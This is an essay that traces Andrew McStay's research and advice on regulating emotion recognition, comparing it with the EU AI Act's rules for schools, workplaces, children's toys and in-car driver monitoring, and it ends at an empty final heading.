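# Andrew McStay on regulating emotion recognition and the EU AI Act

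## The EU rules on emotion recognition and McStay's early advice to policymakers

Andrew McStay is Professor of Technology and Society at Bangor University in Wales, where he directs the Emotional AI Lab. The lab studies what he calls emotional AI, which are systems that sense, interpret and respond to human emotion through text, voice, faces or bodies. The lab's *Outputs*, a dated list of his work, includes evidence to committees of both Houses of the UK Parliament, the UN's human rights office, and privacy regulators in Britain and Canada.

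The European Union regulates one part of this field, emotion recognition, through its AI Act of 2024. The Act bans the practice at work and in education, with two exceptions, and permits it elsewhere on conditions. McStay was advising policymakers years before the Act existed, and he too generally recommended conditions on its use.

### How emotion recognition works

In *Datafied Bearbaiting and Emotional AI*, McStay and his regular co-author Vian Bakir, a professor of political communication at Bangor, listed the inputs to emotion recognition for a House of Commons committee (Bakir and McStay, 2019). Sentiment analysis software searches words, emojis and pictures for signs of mood. Facial coding uses camera footage or photographs. Voice analytics measures the pace, pauses and tone of speech, not the words. Wearable devices record sweat, muscle tension, heart rhythm, skin temperature and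 breathing, and some headsets record electrical activity in the brain. Sentiment analysis is the only one that Bakir and McStay did not class as biometric, and much of the EU law on emotion recognition depends on that distinction.

A trained model converts the signal into a named state, such as "angry" or "engaged", and whoever runs the system acts on it. For example, a car sounds an alert, an advert changes, or a manager gets a score.

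Much facial coding relies on the basic-emotion approach, which matches expressions to a short fixed list of emotions, such as anger or happiness, and assumes that people everywhere show them in the same way. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen argued for that universality in 1971. Angry people may often scowl, but many keep a straight face, and people also scowl when they concentrate, so a scowl does not show that someone is angry. McStay (2020), in *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, identified this "reverse inference" from expression to emotion as the key problem with face-based systems.

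He was drawing on a 2019 review of the evidence by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. Big Innovation Centre's *Face and Emotion Recognition Technologies* (2020), a brief for a cross-party group of UK parliamentarians, quotes the same review: "It is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile". An expression still carries some information. The brief also cites a 2002 meta-analysis by Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady to support the view that people can recognise certain core elements of emotion across cultures but struggle with subtler differences outside their own group.

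Nadia Bianchi-Berthouze and Temitayo Olugbade of University College London told the parliamentarians about a problem with the training data. Somebody has to label each clip "sad" or "bored", and the label is only the opinion of an observer or of the person in the clip. So a system could match its labels perfectly and still be wrong about how people feel.

McStay accepts most of this criticism but does not dismiss the technology. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a US research body, dismissed facial coding as pseudoscience and linked it with phrenology. McStay called that critique "extreme" in his 2020 paper. In *Hello Automated Empathy* (2021), in Technology and Society, he described an emotion as a state that follows a person's appraisal of a situation that matters to them. To guess emotions better, a system therefore needs data on where the person is, who they are with and what they are trying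 to do. He had already warned in 2020 that collecting more data could be more invasive. A regulator who objects only that the systems do not work has no grounds to oppose a vendor who offers to improve them by monitoring people more closely.

### What the AI Act bans and what it allows

Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

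*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, examines the limits of that definition. Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists eleven emotions as examples, including happiness, disgust, shame and amusement. The definition excludes pain and fatigue, so it does not cover a system that detects a pilot's tiredness to prevent an accident. It also excludes software that only detects a smile, a frown or a raised voice, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion.

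Article 5(1)(f) bans marketing, putting into service or using an AI system to infer people's emotions in a workplace or an education institution, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 justifies the ban partly on the scientific grounds that these systems are unreliable and generalise poorly, which can lead to discrimination. It also cites the imbalance of power between employers and staff, or schools and students, which would remain a reason for the ban however much the technology improved. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch made a similar argument about face recognition in 2020, when he told the UK parliamentarians that accuracy "is not an appropriate criterion" for judging whether a use is legitimate.

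The European Commission's guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, from February 2025, read the two settings broadly. By FPF's account, "workplace" takes in virtual workspaces and recruitment, and "education" takes in every level of study, training institutions and admissions. The guidelines read the exceptions narrowly:

- The medical exception is for uses such as therapy, and then only with devices that carry the CE mark for medical products. General monitoring of stress or burnout does not qualify.
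- The safety exception is for protecting life and health. Guarding property or catching fraud does not qualify.

Either way the use must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and nobody may put the data to another purpose afterwards.

The Act's definition of emotion recognition mentions intentions but the ban does not, so it is unclear whether an employer may use a system that predicts from people's faces on video calls who is about to resign. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too. It is also unclear how the rules apply to a product with another main purpose, such as a meeting transcription tool that also infers the speakers' emotions. A shop may use emotion recognition on its customers, but under the guidelines it should make sure that it is not tracking its employees.

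Under Annex III of the Act, emotion recognition systems that fall outside the ban are high-risk, so their providers must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment. Article 50 separately requires those who deploy emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for some lawful uses against crime.

| Use | Rule | Applies from |
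|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Ban, with medical and safety exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Other emotion recognition from biometric data | Duty to tell the people exposed | 2 August 2026 |
| Other emotion recognition from biometric data | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Inferring emotions from written text alone | Outside both the ban and the definition | – |

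The last row shows the widest gap between the Act and what McStay means by emotional AI. The Act bans employers from analysing the tone of workers' voices on calls for emotion, but this ban does not cover running the wording of their emails through mood-detection software, though data protection law still applies. A chatbot that infers a user's mood only from typed messages is also not an emotion recognition system under the Act.

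The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not contain the ban. The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected that year that inferring emotions with AI was "highly undesirable and should be prohibited", and wanted exceptions only for specified cases such as health or research. Legislators eventually passed a much narrower ban. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the current Article 113, confirms that the Act's first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

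The EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July. The regulation says that late technical standards and slow preparation in the member states made compliance harder than expected. It adds prohibitions on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site about the Act, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so the workplace and education ban stands.

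The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were postponed by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. So as of December 2026, a company that uses emotion recognition on shoppers has to tell them about it but does not yet have to meet the Act's heavier requirements. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification and the Article 50 duties were still in draft in July 2026.

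### McStay's advice from 2017 to March 2021

On data about children's emotions McStay has called for an outright prohibition. His general advice in the years before the Act was milder.

In 2017 McStay sent the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence a submission titled *And Then There's Emotional AI…*. *Emotional AI*, a case study Bangor University wrote for the UK's 2021 research assessment, links the submission to one of the principles in the committee's AI code, that citizens have a right to an education that lets them "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside AI. The link looks weak, because the principle concerns education, not emotion recognition, and universities write these case studies to earn credit for influence.

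McStay took part in an expert workshop in Geneva in February 2018 and submitted a report on the right to privacy in the age of emotional AI. In the Emotional AI Lab's *UN Human Rights Council adoption of 'Right to privacy'* (2021), he noted that the Council's later resolution mentions emotional recognition and the need for "proper safeguards". His own Lab credits his submission for this, saying that no other submission dealt with emotion. If that is right, he helped to obtain a call for safeguards, which suggests allowing the technology under certain conditions.

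In June 2019, McStay and Bakir gave evidence, which is available in full, to the Commons committee for digital, culture, media and sport. The committee was looking into reality television, and they warned about where the format might go. They imagined a revived *Jeremy Kyle Show*, a confrontational British talk show, with live lie detection on screen. They also imagined *Big Brother* contestants wearing sensors whose readings would let producers stir up jealousy or conflict, and election debates in which politicians could watch the audience's emotions and adjust their pitch as they spoke. The harms they listed included coercion of people on screen and the difficulty of challenging a machine's assessment of one's feelings. They also feared that viewers would believe the graphics without question.

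McStay and his co-author made three modest recommendations. Regulators should be aware of the technology, and there should be more discussion with academics. Media and home technology companies should also understand that regulators are "willing to regulate if there is misuse", or if somebody exploits people's vulnerabilities, such as their failure to realise that they have "consented" to profiling at home. The two took a wait-and-see position, proposing no ban or specific rule, and added that the same tools could "serve, entertain and delight".

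McStay went further in his 2020 solo paper. Companies kept telling him that their systems didn't identify anyone. A camera in a billboard, for example, might register that the face in front of it looks bored and change the advert, without recording whose face it was. McStay assumed the claim was true and asked what privacy problem remained.

EU law gave hardly any protection to emotion data that could not identify a person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects personal data, meaning information that can identify a person or single them out. Its definition of biometric data also requires that the data allow or confirm someone's unique identification. Readings that cannot do this are "soft" biometrics, which McStay described as information that is "intimate and sensitive, yet not legally personal". He also pointed out that the GDPR never mentions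 emotions.

He argued that the harm does not depend on identifying anyone. He appealed to dignity, arguing that a person's inner experience has worth of its own and that others should not appropriate it for gain. He also argued that privacy belongs to groups as well as to individuals, borrowing the philosopher Luciano Floridi's image of a fishing net cast for the shoal rather than for any one sardine. Advertisers could, for example, classify the commuters on one railway line as a group by their emotional reactions and treat them differently from commuters elsewhere in the city, without learning anyone's name. In *New paper*, his announcement of the paper on his Lab's site, McStay described the change he wanted as one from "My privacy" to "Our privacy".

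The evidence came from interviews, a workshop and a survey. McStay conducted 108 interviews between 2015 and 2017, and the paper concentrates on the 33 that discussed non-identifying systems: 21 with people in industry, six with privacy organisations and six with lawyers, self-regulators and officials. In September 2016 he ran a workshop in London at which 21 participants, from technology firms to the UK's data protection regulator, drew up a list of dos and don'ts. They agreed that nobody should collect emotion data covertly, whether or not the data identify anyone, and that "users' benefit trumps commercial gain". The survey, conducted online in November 2015, covered 2,068 UK citizens.

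McStay concluded from the interviews and the workshop that there was a "weak consensus" on the need for privacy. Gus Hosein of Privacy International said that emotional AI which identifies nobody "is still taking something from me", but he and the other campaigners did not reject the technology if people had real control over it. Companies said they wanted opt-in consent, and some complained about the lack of clear rules. The exceptions were advertising and retail, where few interviewees saw much wrong with reading emotions in public places. McStay called the consensus weak because the motives behind it differed. Many of the firms held back because they feared seeming creepy to clients and customers, and he expected that fear to fade as the technology became familiar.

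The public was less accommodating, with 50.6% of respondents "not OK" with emotion detection in any form, averaged over five uses that included reactive billboards, games and voice search. Another 30.7% would accept it if it was anonymous, and 8.3% would accept it even with their identity attached. Only age made a notable difference, with 31.4% of those aged 18 to 24 rejecting it outright, compared with 66.3% of those aged 65 and over. McStay took this to mean that younger people shared the consensus and that antagonism would lessen over the coming decades. A single survey cannot show that attitudes will soften, since people who were young in 2015 may grow warier as they age. The answers were also more than four years old when the paper came out, and none of the questions dealt with schools or workplaces.

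McStay urged policymakers to legislate soon, while there was agreement, to regulate "both identifying and group data about emotions". He suggested using Article 9(4) of the GDPR, which lets member states add conditions or limits on the processing of genetic, biometric and health data. This is an awkward choice because the GDPR defines biometric data as data that identify people, and his concern was with data that do not. He wanted binding rules for a kind of data that the law had missed, but he did not ask for a ban on the technology. The principles he found support for were consent, control and openness.

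The AI Act has since closed part of that gap. FPF points out that the Act's definition of biometric data doesn't require unique identification, so a system that analyses a face without identifying the person can fall under the Act. But the data must still be personal data, and FPF interprets the definition of emotion recognition as covering individuals, not groups. Recital 14 makes the scope less clear by tying the term "biometric data" back to the GDPR. McStay's commuters may well remain unprotected.

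In July 2020 Bakir, McStay and the legal scholar Lachlan Urquhart gave a written briefing to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, which produced the brief that quoted Barrett's review. The group's brief called for a clear regulatory framework and an oversight body. These recommendations are the group's own, and McStay was not a witness at the evidence meeting that informed them.

McStay's last general statement before the EU published its plans was his Technology and Society article of 10 March 2021. In it he reported a new UK survey, from 2020, in which 66% of people rejected outright the use of emotion data for political advertising and 58% rejected tracking at work. He wrote that social scholars of technology generally answer "no" when asked whether emotion recognition works, but that the matter is not straightforward because people still dispute what emotions are. When he discussed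 whether the technology is acceptable, he wrote "I do not think there is a binary yes/no answer" and "it depends". He thought a game that uses biometric inputs to improve play, and does all the processing on the player's own device, "has a lot of promise", while using the technology to watch people and judge their performance in workplaces or schools "has less appeal". He expressed this as a mild preference and did not call for the law to enforce it. Six weeks later the Commission published its proposal, which did not ban emotion recognition in workplaces or schools.

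## Schools and children: where McStay calls for prohibition

In November 2022, McStay called for a prohibition on using children's emotion data. His earlier work on children was more accommodating. In a March 2021 paper on toys, he and a co-author asked for close attention from regulators and clearer labels on the box.

### The UN evidence and the toys paper

McStay wrote a paper on classroom technology in 2019. He later cited it, alongside Barrett's review, to support the claim that facial coding works especially badly on children, who are still learning to express emotion.

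The Emotional AI Lab's *UN Committee on the Rights of the Child* (2020) describes evidence about toys and educational technology that McStay and three colleagues sent to that committee while it was drafting guidance on children's rights online. Few children's products used emotional AI at the time, but the group expected more to do so during the 2020s and reported that parents had mixed feelings about it.

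General Comment No. 25, which the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted in 2021, explains how states should apply the Convention on the Rights of the Child to the digital environment. It is soft law. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, says in its *ACHPR AI and Childrens Rights Joint Submission* (2025) that the comment calls for a prohibition on emotional analytics practices that interact with children.

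McStay believes his evidence influenced the text. Bangor University's *UN Committee on the Rights of the Child*, an entry for the UK's next research assessment, records that he led the only submission to focus on emotions and that sections 17, 63 and 64 "seem to have taken this onboard". In 2022 he pointed to paragraphs 42, 62 and 68 instead. The committee also consulted states, experts and 709 children in 28 countries, so the wording could have come from several sources.

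In *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices*, published on 15 March 2021, McStay and Gilad Rosner of the Internet of Things Privacy Forum studied what they called "emotoys". Few such toys existed. One of their examples was Cozmo, a small home robot that the company Anki launched in 2016. It recognised faces, matched expressions to six basic emotions and had "moods" of its own. McStay and Rosner interviewed 13 specialists between August 2019 and May 2020, and in February 2020 they ran an online survey of 1,000 UK parents.

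The interviewees worried most about what the paper calls generational unfairness. Adults and companies record a child's emotional life, and the child has little control over what happens to the record. Josh Golin of the Campaign for Commercial Free Childhood gave the example of a device that suggests how to calm a particular child. The suggestion may be useful at the time, but the company could keep a profile of the child as "prone to tantrums". Stephen Balkam of the Family Online Safety Institute feared that universities, healthcare providers and employers might eventually see such data. Ben Bland, who worked for the emotion-sensing company Sensum, thought that data on negative emotions would be worth the most because "people spend more when depressed".

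None of the 13 fully supported these toys, but several could imagine good ones. Eva Lievens, a children's rights specialist, suggested a toy might comfort a sick and lonely child in hospital. Amelia Vance of the Future of Privacy Forum thought a conversational toy could help a young pupil learn to calm down.

Parents were divided too. On internet-connected toys that process data about a child's emotions, 48% were uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. More parents accepted a wristwatch that reported the child's emotional state to the parent, with 43% comfortable and 37% uncomfortable. Many parents held conflicting views: 43% agreed that such a device would help with their parenting, 59% called it intrusive, and 42% said they wouldn't know what to do with the information. Four in five worried about who would have access to the information. The survey did not explain the technology or mention doubts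 about its accuracy, so the figures are weaker evidence of support for the technology than they appear.

McStay and Rosner recommended "close regulatory attention" and a notice on the toy's box, where parents can see it before they buy the toy and decide whether to consent. If they first learn about the data collection from an app at home, they have already paid, and the child is already excited about the toy. In the survey, 30% of parents ranked packaging as the most important place for this information, more than chose any other option.

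The legal experts McStay and Rosner interviewed wanted better enforcement and no new law. McStay had argued in 2016 and 2018 for a special class of privacy protection based on intimacy, and in 2020 he urged policymakers to legislate on emotion data. In the toys paper, though, he and Rosner accepted that there was "a good case" that existing rules on biometric and personal data were sufficient. This position may reflect the interviews or Rosner's views as much as McStay's own.

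### The 2022 case against classroom systems

McStay was the sole author of *Automated empathy in education*, an essay in *Education Data Futures* (2022), a collection from the Digital Futures Commission and 5Rights. Automated empathy is his wider term for systems that judge or respond to emotion, attention, intention and other mental states. He used it again in the title of his 2023 book, *Automating Empathy*. The term suits schools because vendors there often offer to measure attention or engagement.

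Intel, the chip company, was researching a system of this kind. It used three inputs:

- A camera tracked points on each student's face and the movement of the head and upper body.
- Software followed how the student used the keyboard and mouse.
- A timer measured how long the student took over tasks.

A classroom computer then recorded and predicted engagement during the lesson. No UK school was using it in 2022. Intel had also worked with Classroom Technologies on Class, a product that runs on top of Zoom. Its makers claimed it could detect boredom, distraction or confusion in US students by assessing their expressions against the material they were studying.

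China had gone further, with pilot tests in real classrooms. McStay drew on a 2021 report by the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 to discuss the Class Care System, made by Hanwang Education. Students feigned interest and gamed the system to earn rewards. Neither students nor teachers liked such emotion-based systems, partly because the readings gave teachers nothing to act on. A reading of "inattentive" might mean that the content or the teacher was boring, and the software offered no advice on fixing either problem.

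McStay gave six reasons for rejecting such systems, the first of which was their doubtful validity. Besides the evidence that facial coding works poorly on children, he cited a 2018 study by Lauren Rhue, which found that systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ disproportionately assigned negative emotions, notably anger, to Black people. In a school, such an error could give a teacher a record that wrongly describes a pupil as hostile. In a project about cars, his Lab had also tried to examine how companies build their training data, but found the companies secretive.

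His second reason was that vendors' financial incentives do not match the wellbeing of schoolchildren. He argued that companies use the basic-emotion approach out of "expedience". Matching facial movements to a fixed set of labels is easy to program, and a theory that treats everyone's emotions alike lets a firm sell one product worldwide.

Those incentives lead to the reuse of children's data. A company can train its neural networks on inferences about pupils' emotions and then use the improved networks elsewhere, such as in testing responses to adverts. McStay objected to this even when the company held only aggregated data. He also warned of mission creep, in which a school or somebody else uses the classroom readings for another purpose that affects the child's prospects, such as social scoring.

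McStay's fifth reason was self-censorship, a risk he called "already demonstrated". The evidence for that phrase is rather thin, consisting mainly of ARTICLE 19's findings on China, where the students could gain rewards. A system that did not affect marks or rewards might provoke less acting, although McStay also cited Mark Andrejevic and Neil Selwyn for the view that students will perform according to how they think the camera sees them.

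McStay's last reason was lack of necessity. Data minimisation, a principle of data protection law, requires an organisation to collect only the data it needs, and McStay asked whether successful education needs automated empathy. He saw "genuine value", though, in virtual reality that lets pupils explore a distant place or a historical event, as long as it doesn't profile their bodies or faces.

McStay concluded that automated empathy technologies are "incommensurable with current and near future social values". This is a strong but imprecise condemnation, since it doesn't specify what the law should do. His explicit recommendation in the essay was "critical attention" to systems that deal in aggregates as well as those that identify individuals.

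### Why pseudoscience is not the core problem

McStay put validity first on his list but wrote that pseudoscience "is not the core problem". In 2020 he had warned that more data could make emotion recognition systems more invasive, and in Education Data Futures he applied that warning to children.

If a critic objects that a frown doesn't show that a pupil is confused, the vendor can agree and offer to add context. Each addition answers the scientific criticism but also puts the child under closer watch. The improved system would need data on whether the child is at home or in school, who else is present and who is teaching. It might also use the child's bodily signals, a stored profile of past behaviour, and local norms about showing emotion.

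Jag Minhas of the company Sensing-Feeling similarly told McStay and Rosner that detecting emotion confidently would probably require several kinds of signal at once. He added that the firm would probably avoid products meant mainly for children because of its ethos.

More signals may not even produce the accuracy that vendors promise. McStay and Rosner cited a 2020 study by Bahar Azari and colleagues, in which software given emotion labels matched data to them better than chance. When the software grouped the data without labels, it did not reproduce those categories. The labels may therefore impose divisions that the data do not contain.

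McStay's deeper objection applies even to a system that works. He argued that children need "mental and emotional reserve" to flourish, meaning that some of what they feel should stay unobserved. An accurate system would intrude on this reserve more than an inaccurate one.

### The best case for classroom use

The best case for the technology is a tutor for one pupil, rather than anything like Hanwang's cameras. In the 2010s Sidney D'Mello's Affective AutoTutor used facial coding, body movement and patterns of interaction to detect boredom, confusion and frustration, and responded with encouragement through its own facial expressions and tone of voice. Good human tutors do something similar, but a teacher with a crowded class cannot do it for everyone, and some children have no adequate teacher. McStay accepted that educational technology can improve lives where distance, violence or overcrowding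 makes schooling difficult. In 2021 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also saw facial expressions and eye tracking as a way to understand engagement and design better materials.

The law could require such a tutor to do all its processing on the pupil's device, forbid the company to keep the readings or train other products on them, and bar the school from seeing them. These conditions would remove most of the danger from reuse and mission creep, and the company would have less to gain from watching children. So three of McStay's six reasons support strict conditions about as well as they support a ban. McStay himself saw promise in on-device processing for games in March 2021.

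Accuracy, self-consciousness and necessity are harder to address through regulation. Monitoring faces may be unnecessary, since a tutor could often spot confusion from wrong answers or by asking. A defender would have to show that pupils learn more when the software also monitors their faces, and McStay described the AutoTutor without discussing whether they did. The argument from reserve is a value judgement that no trial could settle. A defender can reply that teachers watch pupils' faces all day, but a teacher's glance leaves no record, and pupils can usually tell when a teacher is looking at them.

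### The call for prohibition and the AI Act

McStay announced the essay on his Lab's site on 22 November 2022, in a notice titled *Contribution to open access book (5RightsFoundation and the Digital Futures Commission)*. He gave the conclusion as "any labelling or processing of data about child emotion should be prohibited", even where the law does not count the data as personal. This is much stronger than "critical attention". He wrote "we" throughout the notice, but both it and the essay carry only his name.

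McStay may have meant the sentence to apply only to schools and educational products, since he was announcing an essay about education. Read literally, though, it applies in every setting, with no medical or safety exception. It would rule out Lievens's toy for children in hospital. It would also make emotion recognition in shops very difficult because, as McStay and Rosner noted, cameras in public places inevitably collect data about children. Even a teacher's note that a pupil seemed upset would be data about child emotion, though McStay can hardly have meant to include that.

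The AI Act's ban on emotion inference in education institutions now covers much of what the essay opposed. A European school that used cameras to infer its pupils' emotions would break the law unless it had a medical or safety reason. The Act is less clear on aggregate data. Vendors often say they measure only the overall attention or happiness of a class, which could put a system outside the Act's definition because that definition may not cover groups. But the software has to process each face before it can calculate an average, and McStay noted that data protection law sets no minimum time for which personal data must exist. A class-wide reading might therefore still fall under the ban. McStay did not want to depend on this brief processing, so he relied on his earlier argument for group privacy, and his wording would prohibit class averages whether or not the Act does.

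The Act's definition may also miss a product that uses only one of Intel's three inputs. Without a camera, a product that inferred frustration only from slow answers might not use biometric data, but McStay's prohibition would still apply to it.

The gap is wider at home. If a school used software such as Class for remote lessons, the ban would probably still apply to pupils at home, because the school would be the user. It is harder to argue that the ban covers a tutoring app bought by a parent, and it normally does not cover toys. The Act separately prohibits AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age in ways that distort behaviour and cause significant harm, but a toy can detect a child's emotions without doing that. A toy that analyses tone of voice for emotion will be classed as high-risk from December 2027, but one that infers mood only from the child's words probably will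 not count as emotion recognition.

The Act's requirement to tell people about emotion recognition also fits the home poorly. It applies to whoever deploys the system, and the Act does not count a parent using a product privately as a deployer. The notice on the box that McStay and Rosner proposed in 2021 would partly fill that gap.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act protected children less than McStay thought. He wrote in the essay that it classed emotion recognition with children, in toys as well as education, as high risk, but the proposal had no such category. In education, its high-risk list covered systems that decide admissions or assess students. The list mentioned detecting emotional states only in policing and migration. For most other emotion recognition, the proposal only required that people be informed. A toy could be high-risk under EU product-safety law, whether or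 not it sensed emotion. Legislators later added emotion recognition in general to the high-risk list.

### The 2025 report for Canada's privacy regulator

McStay returned to the subject with Rosner in a project for Canada, which has a different privacy law. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's grant record, *The Machine-Readable Child*, lists an award of $81,464 to Rosner's organisation for work between June 2024 and March 2025. The regulator funded the research, but the opinions are the researchers' own.

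Rosner and McStay (2025), in *The Machine-Readable Child*, examined whether PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector, could govern emotional AI used with children in education, toys, gaming and AI companions. They interviewed child advocates, regulators, scholars and privacy experts, and compared PIPEDA with the GDPR, the AI Act and the UN convention. According to their published summary, PIPEDA has no specific protections for children's data, biometric data or emotion data, and is "currently ill-suited to deter the harms" of emotional AI. They recommended a broad range of changes to privacy law and related regulations.

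They also produced material for companies, including guidelines for developing and selling these products in Canada and a privacy impact assessment, a structured check that a maker or assessor can use to find privacy risks. This material helps companies with products that McStay's 2022 sentence, read literally, would forbid.

In the summary, Rosner and McStay neither call for a ban nor reject one. The guidelines do not show which position they favor, since someone who wants certain uses banned may still want safer products while they remain on sale. Because the recommendations are joint, they would not by themselves show that McStay had withdrawn what he wrote under his own name in 2022.

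## Workplaces and cars: surveillance, safety and the limits of the ban

McStay has criticised emotion tracking at work but is not known to have explicitly called for a law against it, so it would be wrong to present the Act's workplace ban as his proposal. He and Lachlan Urquhart asked for strict conditions on emotion tracking in cars.

### McStay's criticism of emotion tracking at work

In the Lab's 2020 UK survey, 58% of people rejected emotion tracking at work outright. The survey also asked about political advertising, smart adverts, schools and cars. In Technology and Society, McStay did not give the sample size or the question's wording, and he described the workplace case only as "emails, cameras and voice".

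That description combines practices that the Act separates. The ban does not cover the text of emails, and some of the 58% may have objected mainly to the emails. The figures for adverts, schools and cars were similar, so the survey does not show that people regard work as a special case.

Research from the United States gives a better idea of why workers object. Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan reviewed it in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), published in the computing magazine Interactions. In one survey of 395 US adults about hypothetical workplace uses, a third saw no benefit to themselves as employees, and those who saw some benefit still had serious concerns. Workers said that trying to make the system read them favourably would make them anxious and distracted. A separate study looked at 14 job seekers who had experienced interviews that used emotion AI.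 Their fears included that the software would expect women to smile more.

Vendors promise better performance and wellbeing, but the workers surveyed expected both to suffer. The survey recorded these expectations and did not measure anyone's work.

McStay returned to the subject of work in his book *Automating Empathy* (2023). It covers the assessment of bodies and voices in physical workplaces and online, and the use of proxies to gauge gig workers' emotions. A delivery platform might, for instance, treat customer ratings as a sign of a courier's mood. Ratings are probably not biometric data, so the Act's ban would probably not apply.

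The book concludes that automated empathy "needs to be inverted if systems are to function ethically". This is a demand for reform, because an inverted system would still operate. When the book came out, McStay wrote in *New open access book* of "the pros and many cons" of the technology and started from the position that people are already entangled with it.

"Inverted" could plausibly mean that a system should serve the person it monitors, though this is an inference. A stress monitor at work would then show its readings only to the worker. The Act is stricter, because its ban covers inferring emotions at work whoever sees the result, and the Commission's guidelines do not accept general stress monitoring as a medical reason. An employer who supplied even a worker-only monitor would probably break the law.

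Other members of the Emotional AI Lab have studied workplaces more directly. The Lab lists a 2022 paper by Urquhart, Alexander Laffer and Diana Miranda on what the UK public thinks of workplace surveillance by AI. McStay did not co-write it, so it is not evidence of his position.

### How a car monitors its driver

McStay and Urquhart (2022), in *In cars (are we really safest of all?)*, examined emotional AI in cars, a use that governments encourage. They interviewed 13 specialists between March and July 2020, including engineers, privacy experts, an insurance consultant and an EU policymaker, and then compared their findings with the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

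Cars usually monitor the driver with a driver-facing camera, which costs less than a combination of several sensors. Software locates the face and certain points on the body to detect whether the driver is drowsy, distracted or using a phone. It can also look for expressions of anger, fear or joy, so a company that has installed the camera to detect drowsiness can add emotion recognition through software. Other sensors may measure heart rate, breathing, voice, or touch on the steering wheel and seats.

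A system in a car can also assess the driver without monitoring the driver's body. Gawain Morrison, who founded the emotion-sensing company Sensum, described using outward-facing sensors to track the white lines on the road, along with records of how the car speeds up and slows down. If an engine revs hard on a flat, empty road, a system might label the driver "aggressive".

Emotion could matter for safety in cars that drive themselves part of the time. Gary Burnett, a specialist in how people interact with vehicles, explained that such a car may hand control back to the driver when it encounters a problem. It would need to detect whether the driver was awake and attentive, and if the driver was too agitated it might pull over instead. Seth Grimes, a consultant on emotional AI, called the idea of systems that look for anger or drowsiness "dumb" and thought the companies had a solution and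 were searching for a market.

EU road safety policy encourages driver monitoring. Under Vision Zero, the EU aims to eliminate road deaths by 2050. Its 2019 Vehicle Safety Regulation, which began to apply to new vehicles in mid-2022, requires warnings for drowsiness and distraction. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, made driver monitoring a condition of its top rating in 2020. These measures put the hardware needed for emotion detection in the cabin, though none of them requires a car to detect emotions. Announcing the paper in February 2022, McStay said that many applications of emotional AI would never materialise, but that in-car sensing had financial and policy investment.

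### What McStay and Urquhart objected to, and their conditions

The Vehicle Safety Regulation has its own privacy rules. Monitoring systems must work in a closed loop and delete data immediately after processing, and they may not record continuously or give third parties access to the data. The industry summarises this by saying that cars sense without storing data.

McStay and Urquhart doubted that claim. Suppose a car detects that its driver is tiring and suggests upbeat music. The car may immediately delete the driver's heart rate and facial image, but the music system still has a record of the suggestion, which implies that the driver was tired. The EU's own road safety framework also calls for member states to have access to in-vehicle data when they determine liability for an accident, which is hard if the car has kept none.

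They also expected companies to find new uses for the data. Carmakers have to recover the cost of the sensors, and Burnett thought they would like to use the readings for marketing and product development. Insurers were interested too. Duncan Minty, the insurance consultant, explained that an insurer can set prices for a large group without being accurate about each member, so unreliable emotion data might still affect what people pay. The insurer would need better evidence to reject a claim. Burnett suggested that courts might use cabin data in road rage cases.

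Consent offers drivers little protection. People borrow cars, lease them and buy them used, and the sensors are unobtrusive. McStay and Urquhart cited the European Data Protection Board's position that a seller may not bundle consent to data processing into the contract for a car.

McStay and Urquhart set out to trace where the industry gets its training data, but every interviewee with direct knowledge of carmakers described them as highly secretive. The industry had no common standards for in-cabin sensing, and Euro NCAP preferred to let it set its own. McStay and Urquhart called this lack of standards and independent scrutiny "a red flag" for systems on which lives may depend.

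They argued that the law should class emotional AI in cars as high-risk. They gave two grounds: a failure could cause a crash, and the mix of data in a car would probably make it possible to single out the driver. Under the 2021 proposal, a high-risk classification would have imposed several conditions:

- Developers would have to document how they obtained and labelled their training data, and examine it for bias.
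- The data would have to suit the people and places where the system was going to operate.
- Users would need clear information about what the system could do and where it was unreliable.
- Somebody would have to be able to oversee the system and interrupt it.

McStay and Urquhart saw that oversight would be difficult to design for a moving vehicle, because a badly timed notification or intervention could be dangerous. They wanted developers to test whether real drivers noticed that the system was on. They did not ask for a ban, and they suggested that safety uses in cars might qualify as one of the exceptions to the prohibition on emotion inference that the EU data protection bodies had called for.

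The final Act adopted only part of this. It puts emotion recognition on the high-risk list but does not count fatigue as an emotion. Article 2(2) also leaves the safety components of vehicles mostly to separate EU vehicle law, so few of the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to a carmaker's drowsiness monitor. The 2021 proposal had a similar exemption, which weakens McStay and Urquhart's argument from safety.

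### A camera in a delivery van

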